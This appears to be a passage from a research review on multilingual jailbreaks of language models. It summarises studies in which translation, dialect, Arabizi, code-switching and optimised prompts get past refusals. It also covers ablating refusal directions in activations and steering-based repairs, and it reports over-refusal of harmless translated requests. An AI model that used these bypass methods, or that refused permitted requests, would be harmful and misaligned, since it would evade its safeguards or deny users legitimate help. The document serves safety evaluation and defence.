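In 22 of the 61 configurations, the attack success rate was highest in English, which Zhang and colleagues call the English reversal. Models are therefore not always less safe in languages with fewer resources. In the formula, these models have a δ above zero in other languages that outweighs any extra difficulty.

The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. They aren't independent, since each model behaves much the same way at different settings. Counting each underlying model once gives six out of 16, which is almost the same proportion.

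The reversal is largest in Grok. On average, the Grok configurations gave harmful replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in their safest language, a low-resource one. In the eight configurations without step-by-step reasoning, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's reversal is probably small, because its overall attack success rate was about 3%. The GPT models fitted the older pattern, with many failing most often in a low-resource language.

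Zhang and colleagues tested whether Grok may have seemed safe in low-resource languages only because it didn't understand the requests. They had another model check Grok's replies for signs of incomprehension, and it found them in 2.2%. Correcting for these changed the attack success rates by less than one point, and the rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in every low-resource language. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and replies from the configurations that were weakest in English. They typically found a detailed harmful answer in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language.

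Another possible explanation is that requests written in English work best in English. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found the reversal again on XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations. But the difference they cite between the test sets is that XSafety used Google Translate instead of human translators, which is little evidence of where the requests were first written.

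The matching count of 22 is also a coincidence, because on XSafety eight Grok configurations no longer showed the reversal and eight GPT configurations began to show it. The reversal therefore isn't a fixed trait of a company's models and must depend partly on the requests.

The study has no mechanistic explanation for the reversal, and it covers only commercial models. Neuwinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, which was weaker in English than in translation. On their second test set, though, it was about as weak in Chinese (12.2%) as in English (11.9%).

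### How much bad translation explains

When a model answers a translated request that it refused in English, the translator may have softened the request until it was harmless, or garbled it so badly that the model failed to detect the harm.

Across MultiJail as a whole, translation quality explains very little of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of each request in each language. Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic tools and found that better translations had slightly lower τ values. The correlation was about −0.10, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation. Native speakers of three of the languages then rated 945 translations by hand, and their ratings had practically no correlation with τ.

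Bad translations matter much more in a few extreme cases. The researchers found six severe mistranslations among the requests with the highest values of τ. In one, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up. The native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they rated, although Deng and colleagues had aimed for a pass rate of over 97% when they checked the set in 2023.

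Native speakers reviewed 30 requests that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 mentioned things that mean little outside the United States, such as a Social Security number. Others sounded less threatening or more formal in translation than in English. With only 30 cases reviewed, such mismatches are no more than a plausible explanation for some of the outliers.

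Some of MultiJail's 315 requests aren't harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of them as harmless or mostly harmless, including one from a person who wants to stop criminals from using their credit card details. The benchmark counts a refusal of this request as safe, even though the model should have helped.

Translation quality mattered little in MultiJail's nine languages, but this may not hold for Migone's 78 low-resource languages, where machine translation is probably much more uneven. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gives some idea of how much quality varies. It used OpenAI models to translate 296 harmful requests into four lower-resource languages and a Google model to check the results. Depending on the language, 74.0% to 96.6% of the translations fully preserved both the meaning and the harmful intent, and 93.6% to 100% preserved at least the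 harmful intent.

### When fewer resources mean less safety

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* concludes that studies consistently find models more vulnerable in languages with fewer resources. This is probably still true on average across models, and Aziz and colleagues found in 2026 that refusals fell steeply from one resource tier to the next. However, the pattern is much less reliable for predicting how a particular model will behave.

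Translation weakens refusals most clearly in models that refuse nearly all harmful requests in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested one such model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, on 75 harmful requests. The model gave no harmful answers in English, but 35 of its 375 responses (9.3%) in five other languages, most of them low-resource, were harmful. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 75 requests, the true English rate of harmful answers could be as high as 4%.

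The paper notes that 9.3% is well below the 79% of 2023, but this comparison overstates the improvement because the older figure combines four languages. A comparison with the 35% that GPT-4 averaged in a single low-resource language is fairer, although the models, languages and requests still differ.

The rule fails for models that refuse less reliably in English, such as Grok and the larger Llama, because their refusal rates have less room to fall. It also barely applies to models with strong refusals in every language. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, attacks on GPT-OSS and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded less than 1% of the time in languages from all three tiers. Such low rates leave little room for a gap between languages, although GPT-OSS also refuses many harmless requests.

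The effect of a language's resource tier also depends on the type of attack. When Deng and colleagues put an English jailbreak text in front of the translated requests, ChatGPT's attack success rate was 72.1% in English and 80.9% on average in the other languages. GPT-4's was 28.3% in English and 40.7% in the others. Translation still raised the success rate, but the differences between resource tiers were much smaller than without the jailbreak text. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak text dominated the models' decisions, so the language of the request mattered less.

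For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the pattern is even less regular. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested three models as agents in seven languages, over conversations of several turns. Compared with English, Gemini 3 Flash was more likely to carry out a harmful task in three languages (one high-resource, one medium-resource and one low-resource), while Qwen3-Next was less likely to do so in two, one of them low-resource. A model that accepts a harmful task in another language may still use its tools too poorly to finish it.

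Finally, a model can refuse harmless requests more often when they are translated, even if it refuses harmful ones at about the same rate. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared two small open models in English and 11 other languages. One of them refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, so its attack success rate alone would not show a difference. But the model refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

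## Why a harmful request is recognised but not refused

When a model answers a translated request that it refused in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and still not refused. The difference matters to developers because a model that can't detect harm in a language needs better training in that language, while one that can may need only a small adjustment. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers examine the numbers that the model computes as it reads the request. They generally find that some information about harm survives translation, but they disagree about how much.

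### Activations and directions

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates using the tokens that came before. These numbers are called activations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that appears in most of the studies below, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's numbers to choose the first word of its reply.

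A list of 3,584 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. If harmful requests tend to lie in one part of that space and harmless ones in another, the arrow from the harmless group to the harmful group is a harmfulness direction. To compute it, researchers collect prompts of both kinds, record the activation h(x) of each prompt x at the same layer and token position, and average each group:

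v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ is a group's mean activation and ‖ ‖ is the length of an arrow, so v has a length of one. A prompt's harmfulness score is its projection onto v, which measures how far along the arrow the prompt lies:

s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (5, 6) and a harmless average of (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with the activation (4, 5) scores 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4. The harmful average scores 7.8 and the harmless average 2.8, so the new prompt is closer to the harmful average.

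### Harm and refusal inside the model

The same calculation can find a direction that affects refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models in English. Removing one direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A direction with these two effects is called a refusal direction.

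A refusal direction doesn't necessarily measure harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which also includes markers that the chat software adds. Harmful requests that the model answered were grouped with other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but with accepted requests by the end of the prompt.

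The team also asked models whether harmless instructions could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, but pushing them along the refusal direction generally didn't.

In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the two directions have a cosine of only 0.16, according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026). A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. A single refusal direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds, although pushing along any of them had a similar overall effect.

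Multilingual studies use the terms "harmfulness direction" and "refusal direction" more loosely. Most take the difference in the model's activations between harmful and harmless prompts, at or near the end of the prompt, and some use the first term for the result while others use the second. A direction can be both if it separates harmful from harmless prompts and removing it suppresses refusal.

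### A refusal direction shared across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction computed in one language works in others. They built PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless English prompts with Google translations into 13 languages. Removing the direction computed from English prompts made models answer harmful requests in the other languages too. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, with models answering around 90% of harmful requests or more. Adding a direction reduced compliance with harmful requests, in most languages to nearly zero.

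The team's claim covers only "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably. One low-resource language in the set didn't qualify. Adding the English direction to Google's Gemma 2 reduced the share of harmful requests it answered in that language from 58% to 28%, compared with zero in most other languages.

If languages share a refusal direction, translated requests must avoid refusal for some other reason. Wang and colleagues think that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

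Llama answered only 3.5% of harmful requests in German but 82.9% in the low-resource language, even though the silhouette score was higher in the low-resource language, at 0.32. The researchers attribute the higher score to unusually compact groups. Whatever the reason, the score is a poor predictor of where refusals are weak.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more low-resource languages. The model answered 24.7% of harmful requests in one of them and about 90% in the other two. Adding the English refusal direction reduced those two higher rates to 41% and 43%.

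Directions computed from those two languages were much weaker. Ivanova concludes that they don't reliably affect refusal in any language, but removing one of them raised harmful compliance in the better-protected language from 25% to 72%. These directions seem to contain some of the refusal signal, mixed with a lot of noise.

### Separable scores that are too low

Aziz and colleagues used PolyRefuse to test whether a model's activations fail to represent harm or represent it too weakly to cause a refusal. They extended the set to 23 languages, each with the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

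The average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, but the size of the fall varied widely between models. Gemma's rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, Qwen's from 85.6% to 28.8% and Llama's from 83.5% to 32.5%. GPT-4o-mini labelled the replies, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample of 600. Most of its errors were answers labelled as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower.

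The researchers computed one harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages together. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusals of harmful requests in those languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal. They then scored the prompts in the other 13 languages along this direction.

The AUC measured how well the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them. Several model-language combinations had a high AUC despite a low refusal rate.

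But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average. The AUC can't detect this, because it only compares prompts within a language. In the following invented example, a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5:

| Language | Scores of harmful prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | All four harmful ones |
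| Low-resource | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | None |

In each language, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. In the low-resource language, though, all eight scores are below 5 and the model answers every prompt. A threshold of 2.5 would perfectly separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones there.

A real model has no threshold setting for a developer to lower, but raising the scores should have much the same effect. Aziz and colleagues tested this by adding the direction in increasing amounts. Refusals recovered in many cases, and languages with fewer resources needed a larger amount, as expected from their lower scores. Some harmful prompts still got an answer.

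This explanation is closer to that of Wang and colleagues than it first appears. They found that the harmful requests a model answered lay between its harmful and harmless groups, which is where prompts with reduced scores would be. Their silhouette score also uses distances between whole activations, which vary in many ways unrelated to harm, so two groups can have a low silhouette score and still separate almost perfectly along one direction.

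"Recognised" here means only that a classifier can detect from the model's activations that a request is harmful. That doesn't prove the model uses this information when it replies.

### A repair that resets the threshold

Aziz and colleagues use this diagnosis to correct the model's behaviour without retraining it. They first compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and train a small classifier on how prompts score along these directions. They adjust the classifier to a low-resource language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. When the classifier labels a new prompt harmful, the method adds the shared harmfulness direction to the model's activations, which makes a refusal more likely. When it labels the prompt harmless, the method removes that direction.

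They measured success by selectivity, which is the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything therefore scores zero. They compared their repair with two earlier methods that also adjust activations, CAST and AdaSteer, and gave all three the same training examples. These are the averages over three models and six low-resource languages:

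| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| New repair | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The new repair gains about 20 points over both CAST and the unmodified models, since CAST did no better than no repair. AdaSteer's selectivity of 6.8 understates how well it can perform. With its own released training data it averaged about 29, though that is also below the figure for no repair.

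Qwen and Gemma got most of the benefit without any examples from the low-resource languages. Llama's selectivity, however, fell from 26.6 to 19.0 without those examples and rose to 41.5 with them. The repair barely changed the models' scores on a multilingual knowledge test.

The models still answered about a third of harmful requests, for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the remaining failures harmless, so better calibration might fix them. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of the failures harmful, but the model answered them even after the method had added the direction, so changing a threshold won't help with those.

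### Four African languages and the retained component

Two months later, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They built LoDNA, a dataset in four African languages based on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that models should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then wrote a second version of each to suit local usage and culture. The team compared the activations that both versions produced in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with those produced by the English originals.

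Their main measure is the retained component, the percentage of the English refusal signal that is present in another language:

retained component = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

Each r is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless prompts in that language and, unlike v, keeps its original length. Suppose r_English is (10, 0) and r_other is (1, 5). The retained component is 10/100, or 10%, because harmful and harmless prompts in the second language differ almost entirely in a way unrelated to the English difference. A negative value means that harmful prompts in that language score lower than harmless ones along the English direction.

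The retained component was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of three models and four languages. The exception was Llama in one language, at 27%. For the directly translated prompts, the component was negative in six combinations.

Adapting the prompts to local usage made little difference. The directions for the translated and adapted versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent the meaning of both versions similarly, but it is weak evidence. The formula subtracts the same harmless average from both versions, which makes the results more alike, and some adapted prompts barely differ from the translations. In one published pair, only the word for "fake" changes.

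The researchers conclude that the models represent these concepts without connecting them to refusal. They give the example of a fluent reply that complies with a harmful request, and write that the model clearly understood the request. However, according to the note printed with that example, the model failed to understand one version of the request and had a limited understanding of the other.

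### How far the two results conflict

A low retained component can occur alongside a high AUC. The retained component is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts in another language, as a percentage of the gap in English. The AUC depends on how large the gap is relative to the spread within each group. If the average scores are 10 points apart in English and 1 point apart in another language, the retained component is 10%. But if scores within each group in that language vary by only a tenth of a point, harmful and harmless prompts still separate perfectly. A small retained component could be another sign of the low scores that Aziz and colleagues found.

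The negative values are harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found an AUC well above 0.5 in every language they tested. A negative value means that the average harmful prompt scores below the average harmless one, which would normally give an AUC below 0.5. The two studies share two models and two languages, and the retained component for direct translations was negative in three of those four combinations.

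The choice of layer might explain part of this. In Ivanova's experiment, the direction for one low-resource language was at right angles to the English one at the layer where she took her main measurements, but more closely aligned with it several layers later. Oppong and colleagues took their main measurements at layer 16 in every model, while Aziz and colleagues used the layer where removing the direction had the greatest effect, which was layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. This difference could matter for Llama, but it is too small to explain much in Qwen.

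The harmless prompts are a more likely cause. Oppong and colleagues took them from one dataset for English and from others for the African languages, including a collection of translated sentences. The harmful and harmless prompts therefore also differ in topic, length and style, in ways that vary by language. That variation could reduce the retained component even if a model represented harm identically in every language.

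Aziz and colleagues avoided that problem by translating the same prompts into every language, but their design could instead overstate how well a direction detects harm. Their harmful and harmless prompts come from different English collections and differ in more than harm. Translation preserves those differences in each language, so a direction could separate the groups partly by topic or style.

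### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Balani and Panda (2026) tested for this problem in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for English prompts and applied it to nine other languages. In one version, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from an unrelated collection. In the other, all the prompts came from XSTest, a test set whose harmless questions use dangerous-sounding words, such as "kill" in a question about ending a computer process.

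For Qwen2.5-7B, the average AUC in each tier was:

| Language of the prompts | Unrelated harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| High-resource | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Medium-resource | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Low-resource | 0.989 | 0.713 |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave almost the same result in low-resource languages, where the average fell from 0.96 to 0.71. The classifier seems to work nearly as well in low-resource languages as in English when the harmless prompts are easy. It loses much of its ability to detect harm when they are difficult, although it remained clearly better than chance in two of the three low-resource languages.

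Poor translation may explain some of the fall. The researchers used a small translation model, and XSTest's harmless questions often depend on a double meaning that translation can destroy. They tried to check this by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. One low-resource and two medium-resource languages had almost identical translation scores, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in the low-resource language and by 0.02 and 0.04 in the others. But these scores measure overlapping characters, so they could miss one crucial mistranslated word.

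Tokenisation is another possible cause. The AUC tended to fall more in languages where the tokeniser splits text into more pieces. Once the researchers accounted for both this and translation quality, the resource tier no longer had a statistically significant effect. Nine languages are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also used closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. Its classifiers could still detect harm in most languages, but they came close to chance in the later layers for some of the languages with the least training text.

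Aziz and colleagues are therefore right that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain most of the failures in their tests. But the phrase "Action Failures, Not Representation Failures" in their title goes too far in ruling out representation failures, because the information seems to be weaker and less precise in low-resource languages.

This also affects their repair. They tested its classifier on two other collections of harmful prompts and it did well, especially in Gemma, but the harmless prompts still came from PolyRefuse. A repaired model might refuse far more than 12.7% of harmless questions if they sounded dangerous.

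### Evidence from small open models

Almost all these multilingual results come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024. Researchers need access to a model's activations for this work, and companies don't give outsiders that access to their commercial models. Larger models may represent low-resource languages better, or connect harm to refusal differently.

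*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) is a small exception because it includes a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1 70B. Adding a direction computed only from English raised the model's refusal rate for harmful prompts by 96 to 100 percentage points in four African languages. How strongly this supports a direction shared across languages is unclear, because Faruna didn't measure how many harmless prompts the 70B model refused after the change. The same method made the smaller Llama 3 8B refuse nearly every harmless prompt.

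In a manual check of the 70B model's output in two of the languages, 84% and 92% of the apparent refusals were genuine. In the smaller models, most apparent refusals were deflections that expressed uncertainty about the language. In one medium-resource language, the method reduced the 70B model's refusals by 20 points. A direction computed from English can make a model less safe in another language, so a developer would have to test each language before using the method.

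This research also does not explain why some commercial models, such as Grok, give more harmful answers in English than in translation. All three models that Aziz and colleagues examined refused harmful requests most reliably in English.

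## Dialects, scripts and mixed languages

Most of the studies so far compared languages in their standard written form, but many people write to chatbots the way they text friends, using dialect, spelling their language in Latin letters or switching languages mid-sentence. Safety training rarely includes examples like these, so mismatched generalisation should weaken refusals here too, even in languages with plenty of training text. Small open models do often refuse less, but some of the most striking results have another cause.

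### Everyday ways of writing

A dialect is the variety of a language used in a region or community, such as Egyptian Arabic or Singapore English. A register is a style that suits an occasion, such as legal prose. Classical Chinese, a concise written style no longer in everyday use, is also a register.

Transliteration means writing a language in another script. Many Arabic speakers text in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits, with no official spelling. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026), a survey of how people use Arabizi, the researchers had to add letter correspondences to their starting table by hand.

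Code-switching is mixing languages within a conversation or sentence, as bilingual people often do. Machine-translated style, or translationese, is the slightly unnatural wording that translation software produces. A chatbot is likely to receive it whenever someone uses such software to write in a language they don't know well.

Developers often make multilingual safety examples by translating English ones, and the translations usually use each language's standard variety and script. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed-language text, recommends adding code-switched examples to safety training.

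### Four versions of each request

In July 2026, Ifebi and colleagues published the Minionese benchmark, which compares several of these forms directly. They paired 385 harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless ones of similar length and structure. They produced four versions of every pair in 18 languages: a plain translation, a code-switched version, a transliteration and a translationese version. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, and sorted the languages into four resource tiers, where the first tier has the most training text.

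With plain translation, Llama's average attack success rate rose from about 8% in the first tier to nearly 80% in the fourth. Qwen's fourth-tier average was about 55% and Aya's about 35%. The researchers also tested translationese, which they made by running the text through translation software repeatedly. It followed a similar pattern but often had higher rates in the middle tiers. In one second-tier language, Aya's rate was 14% with plain translation and 51% with translationese. Some requests may have lost part of their harmful meaning through the repeated translation.

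Transliteration results depended more on the script than on the tier. The rate was between 84% and 99% in several first- and second-tier languages that don't normally use Latin letters, and close to zero in many languages that do. The rate for code-switching varied least between tiers and was moderate to high in all four.

Across all four versions, the models' behaviour changed sharply between the second and third tiers. The table shows the share of combinations of a language and a version in which each model mostly refused:

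| Resource tier | Llama | Qwen | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Second | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| Third | 31% | 50% | 31% |

The drop is large, but it depends partly on how the researchers grouped the languages. They put Turkish in the third tier and Arabic in the second, although Turkish has twice as many pages in Common Crawl. One third-tier language was an outlier, with a rate of at least 95% under plain translation in two of the models. The third tier has only 16 combinations, and models mostly refused in six or seven fewer combinations there than in the second tier. The outlier could account for up to four of that difference.

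The figures for the fourth tier are slightly inconsistent. Ifebi and colleagues report that Aya mostly complied in 95% of the combinations there, which would be 19 out of 20. But they also report a rate of zero for two transliterated languages in that tier, so the count can't be higher than 18.

A bigger problem is that the benchmark counts any coherent reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the model misunderstood the request. This matters most for transliteration, because a small model may not understand the romanised text at all. Some of the success rates near 99% could therefore consist largely of deflections.

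The low rates are also odd because romanising a language that already uses Latin letters should change little apart from the accents. Yet in two such languages in the fourth tier, Qwen's rate fell from at least 75% with plain translation to zero with transliteration. Ifebi and colleagues attribute the pattern to script, but the drop seems too large for missing accents to explain. Something else about how they made or scored the transliterated versions may be responsible.

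### Undetected harm and harm below the threshold

Ifebi and colleagues also sorted the failures by whether the harm went undetected or was detected but gave too weak a signal to cause a refusal.

In the first three tiers, their classifiers detected harm with an AUC of at least 0.85 in all three models. Attacks still often succeeded in the third tier, more likely because the harm signal fell below the threshold for refusal than because the models missed the harm. This agrees with the low harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues found. In the fourth-tier languages where the classifiers performed close to chance, the models seem to have missed the harm. Most failures combined both problems to some degree. The researchers found no case in which a model had a strong enough signal of harm and still suppressed the refusal.

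However, the researchers didn't alter the activations to see whether refusals came back, so the evidence is only correlational. Their main activation measurements also cover only plain translation. The researchers suggest that romanising a language hides the harm from the model, and that code-switching disrupts its handling of which language it is reading. These are reasonable guesses, but the published measurements don't test them. If a model can't read a romanised request, it misses the harm only because it misses everything else in the request too.

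### Arabic in five forms

For *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested five small open models on 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts. Each prompt came in Modern Standard Arabic, two dialects, Arabizi and a "noisy" version with artificially distorted text. Averaged over the models, the refusal rates were:

| Form of Arabic | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
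|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard | 91.4% | 8.5% |
| Levantine | 85.3% | 11.2% |
| Egyptian | 83.0% | 15.9% |
| Noisy | 83.7% | 19.4% |
| Arabizi | 50.1% | 24.2% |

The two dialects lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 6 to 8 points on average, about as much as noise did, while Arabizi lowered them by 41 points. The models refused between 22.9% and 83.8% of the harmful Arabizi prompts. The two that refused the most also refused 45% and 50% of the harmless ones. Depending on the model, a person who writes in Arabizi may therefore get less protection or less help.

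Software produced all the variants. Reviewers judged 27 of 30 sample prompts in each dialect to be natural or mostly natural, but only 22 of 30 in Arabizi. The guard model that labelled refusals agreed with human reviewers 77.5% of the time on Arabizi, compared with 90% on standard Arabic. These problems make the Arabizi figures rough, but they probably don't explain a fall of 41 points.

Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack can exaggerate harm. In the study, reviewers read 44 replies in which a model had failed to refuse a harmful prompt effectively, and judged 25 of them harmful. The other 19 were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

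Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, found the opposite effect in 12 South Asian languages, where romanisation made attacks less successful. Across 12 models, the average attack success rate was 75.5% in the native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in a mixture of the two.

But most of the test tasks were harmless passages combined with adversarial wording, so a "success" usually meant that a model had agreed to do something harmless. Models had to give their decision in a fixed format, and an invalid answer counted as an abstention instead of a success. Romanised text may have lowered the success rate by making the format harder to follow. The result is therefore weak evidence that romanisation makes models safer.

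### Code-switching

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024), an early test of code-switching, combined up to ten languages in a single request. Across ten models, these requests produced 46.7% more successful attacks than standard English ones. This is a useful stress test, but hardly anyone mixes ten languages in ordinary writing.

*Going PLACES* (2026) examined more ordinary language mixing in prompts for image generators. Google's guard model ShieldGemma flagged 2.13% of the prompts in English but not when they were code-switched. It flagged fewer than 10% of the English prompts in total, so code-switching got more than a fifth of the flagged prompts past the filter.

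Neither a shortage of training text nor poor comprehension fully explains such failures. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models that accept spoken requests in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, all high-resource languages. Attacks succeeded most often when the speech was in a language other than English or mixed two non-English languages. Several models that did well on multilingual reasoning tests still had high attack success rates.

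### Dialect or prompt optimisation?

Some researchers combine an unusual variety of a language with automated prompt optimisation, in which software rewrites a request to get it past a model's refusals. When such a prompt works, it isn't clear whether the language variety contributed.

Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time to find out which of them matter. An earlier study had found that optimised prompts in classical Chinese could get past models' safeguards. In September, Xu extended the method to Shanghainese and Cantonese, which millions of people speak today. The experiment used 50 AdvBench requests, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner, with 1,800 evaluations in all. The optimised English figure in the table comes from an additional test with culture-neutral wording:

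| Language of the prompt | Attack success rate without optimisation | With optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0–2% | 100% |
| Standard Mandarin | 2–6% | 98–100% |
| Classical Chinese, Shanghainese or Cantonese | 0–8% | 100% |

Plain Mandarin requests succeeded only a few per cent of the time, while optimised Shanghainese prompts reached 100%. The dialect explains little of this increase, because optimised prompts in standard Mandarin succeeded almost as often. Local cultural references weren't necessary either, since prompts with culture-neutral wording reached 100% in English, Mandarin and a generic Chinese register, and took fewer attempts on average.

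Xu therefore recommends that any test of optimised dialect prompts also run the same optimisation in the standard language. Without this control, researchers can't tell whether they have found a weakness in how a model handles the dialect or a general weakness to optimised prompts.

Dialect could still have an effect that this experiment didn't detect. Nearly every prompt succeeded, which left little room for a dialect to raise the success rate, so harder requests or a more resistant model might reveal a difference. The number of attempts varied by up to a factor of two across the three varieties. The design also doesn't fully separate the effect of rewriting a request from the effect of trying repeatedly.

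The near-perfect success rates also depend on which model grades the replies. GPT-4o graded all of them, including its own. When Xu had Alibaba's Qwen-Max regrade part of the data, the success rate of optimised prompts fell from 100% to 88.8%, while the rate for the other prompts stayed near 2%.

Bonus points from a keyword check make a much bigger difference to the scores. Without them, GPT-4o would count only about 5% of the 303 replies in this subsample as successes. About half of the replies were to optimised prompts, so GPT-4o would count at most a tenth of those. Qwen-Max would still count nearly nine in ten. Xu treats this as a matter of where to set the cut-off, since both judges rank the replies in a similar order. But if GPT-4o's stricter grading is right, the success rates are far below 100% and differences between the varieties could have gone unnoticed.

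Dialect can be enough by itself, despite the low rates for plain dialect. The small models in the Arabic tests refused less in dialect without any optimisation. Xu's two models probably understand regional varieties much better than those models do. Shanghainese and Cantonese also share most of their written characters with Mandarin, while Arabizi changes the spelling of every word.

### English dialects and harmless requests

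A missing comparison with the standard language can also mislead when nobody is attacking a model. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) reported a "dialect jailbreak" in English. They asked two open models to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia articles on politics, religion, race and gender. In some prompts the user stated a race or nationality. In others, the instruction was in African American Language or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The Qwen model never refused, and Google's Gemma 3 12B refused at these rates:

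| Instruction | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no identity stated | 4.5% |
| African American Language | 5.4% |
| Singlish | 0.8% |
| Standard English, user says he is White | 20.7% |
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 28.9% |
| Standard English, user says he is Singaporean | 18.8% |

The supposed jailbreak effect comes mainly from comparing dialect prompts with prompts that state an identity. Compared with standard English, African American Language didn't reduce refusals. Singlish did, but the study used only one instruction in each dialect, so the wording rather than the dialect could be the reason.

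Almost 98% of these refusals were requests for more context, such as the rest of the sentence, and only 38 replies were outright refusals. The test contained no deliberately harmful requests. Its results are stronger evidence that Gemma is less helpful to people who state their race or nationality, including White users, than they are evidence that dialect gets past its safeguards.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found only a small difference in refusals between dialects when models were asked to judge people's traits from tweets. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of the prompts with tweets in African American Language and 39% of those in standard English. Two larger models hardly ever refused. A model that never refuses can still make prejudiced judgements, which these figures don't measure.

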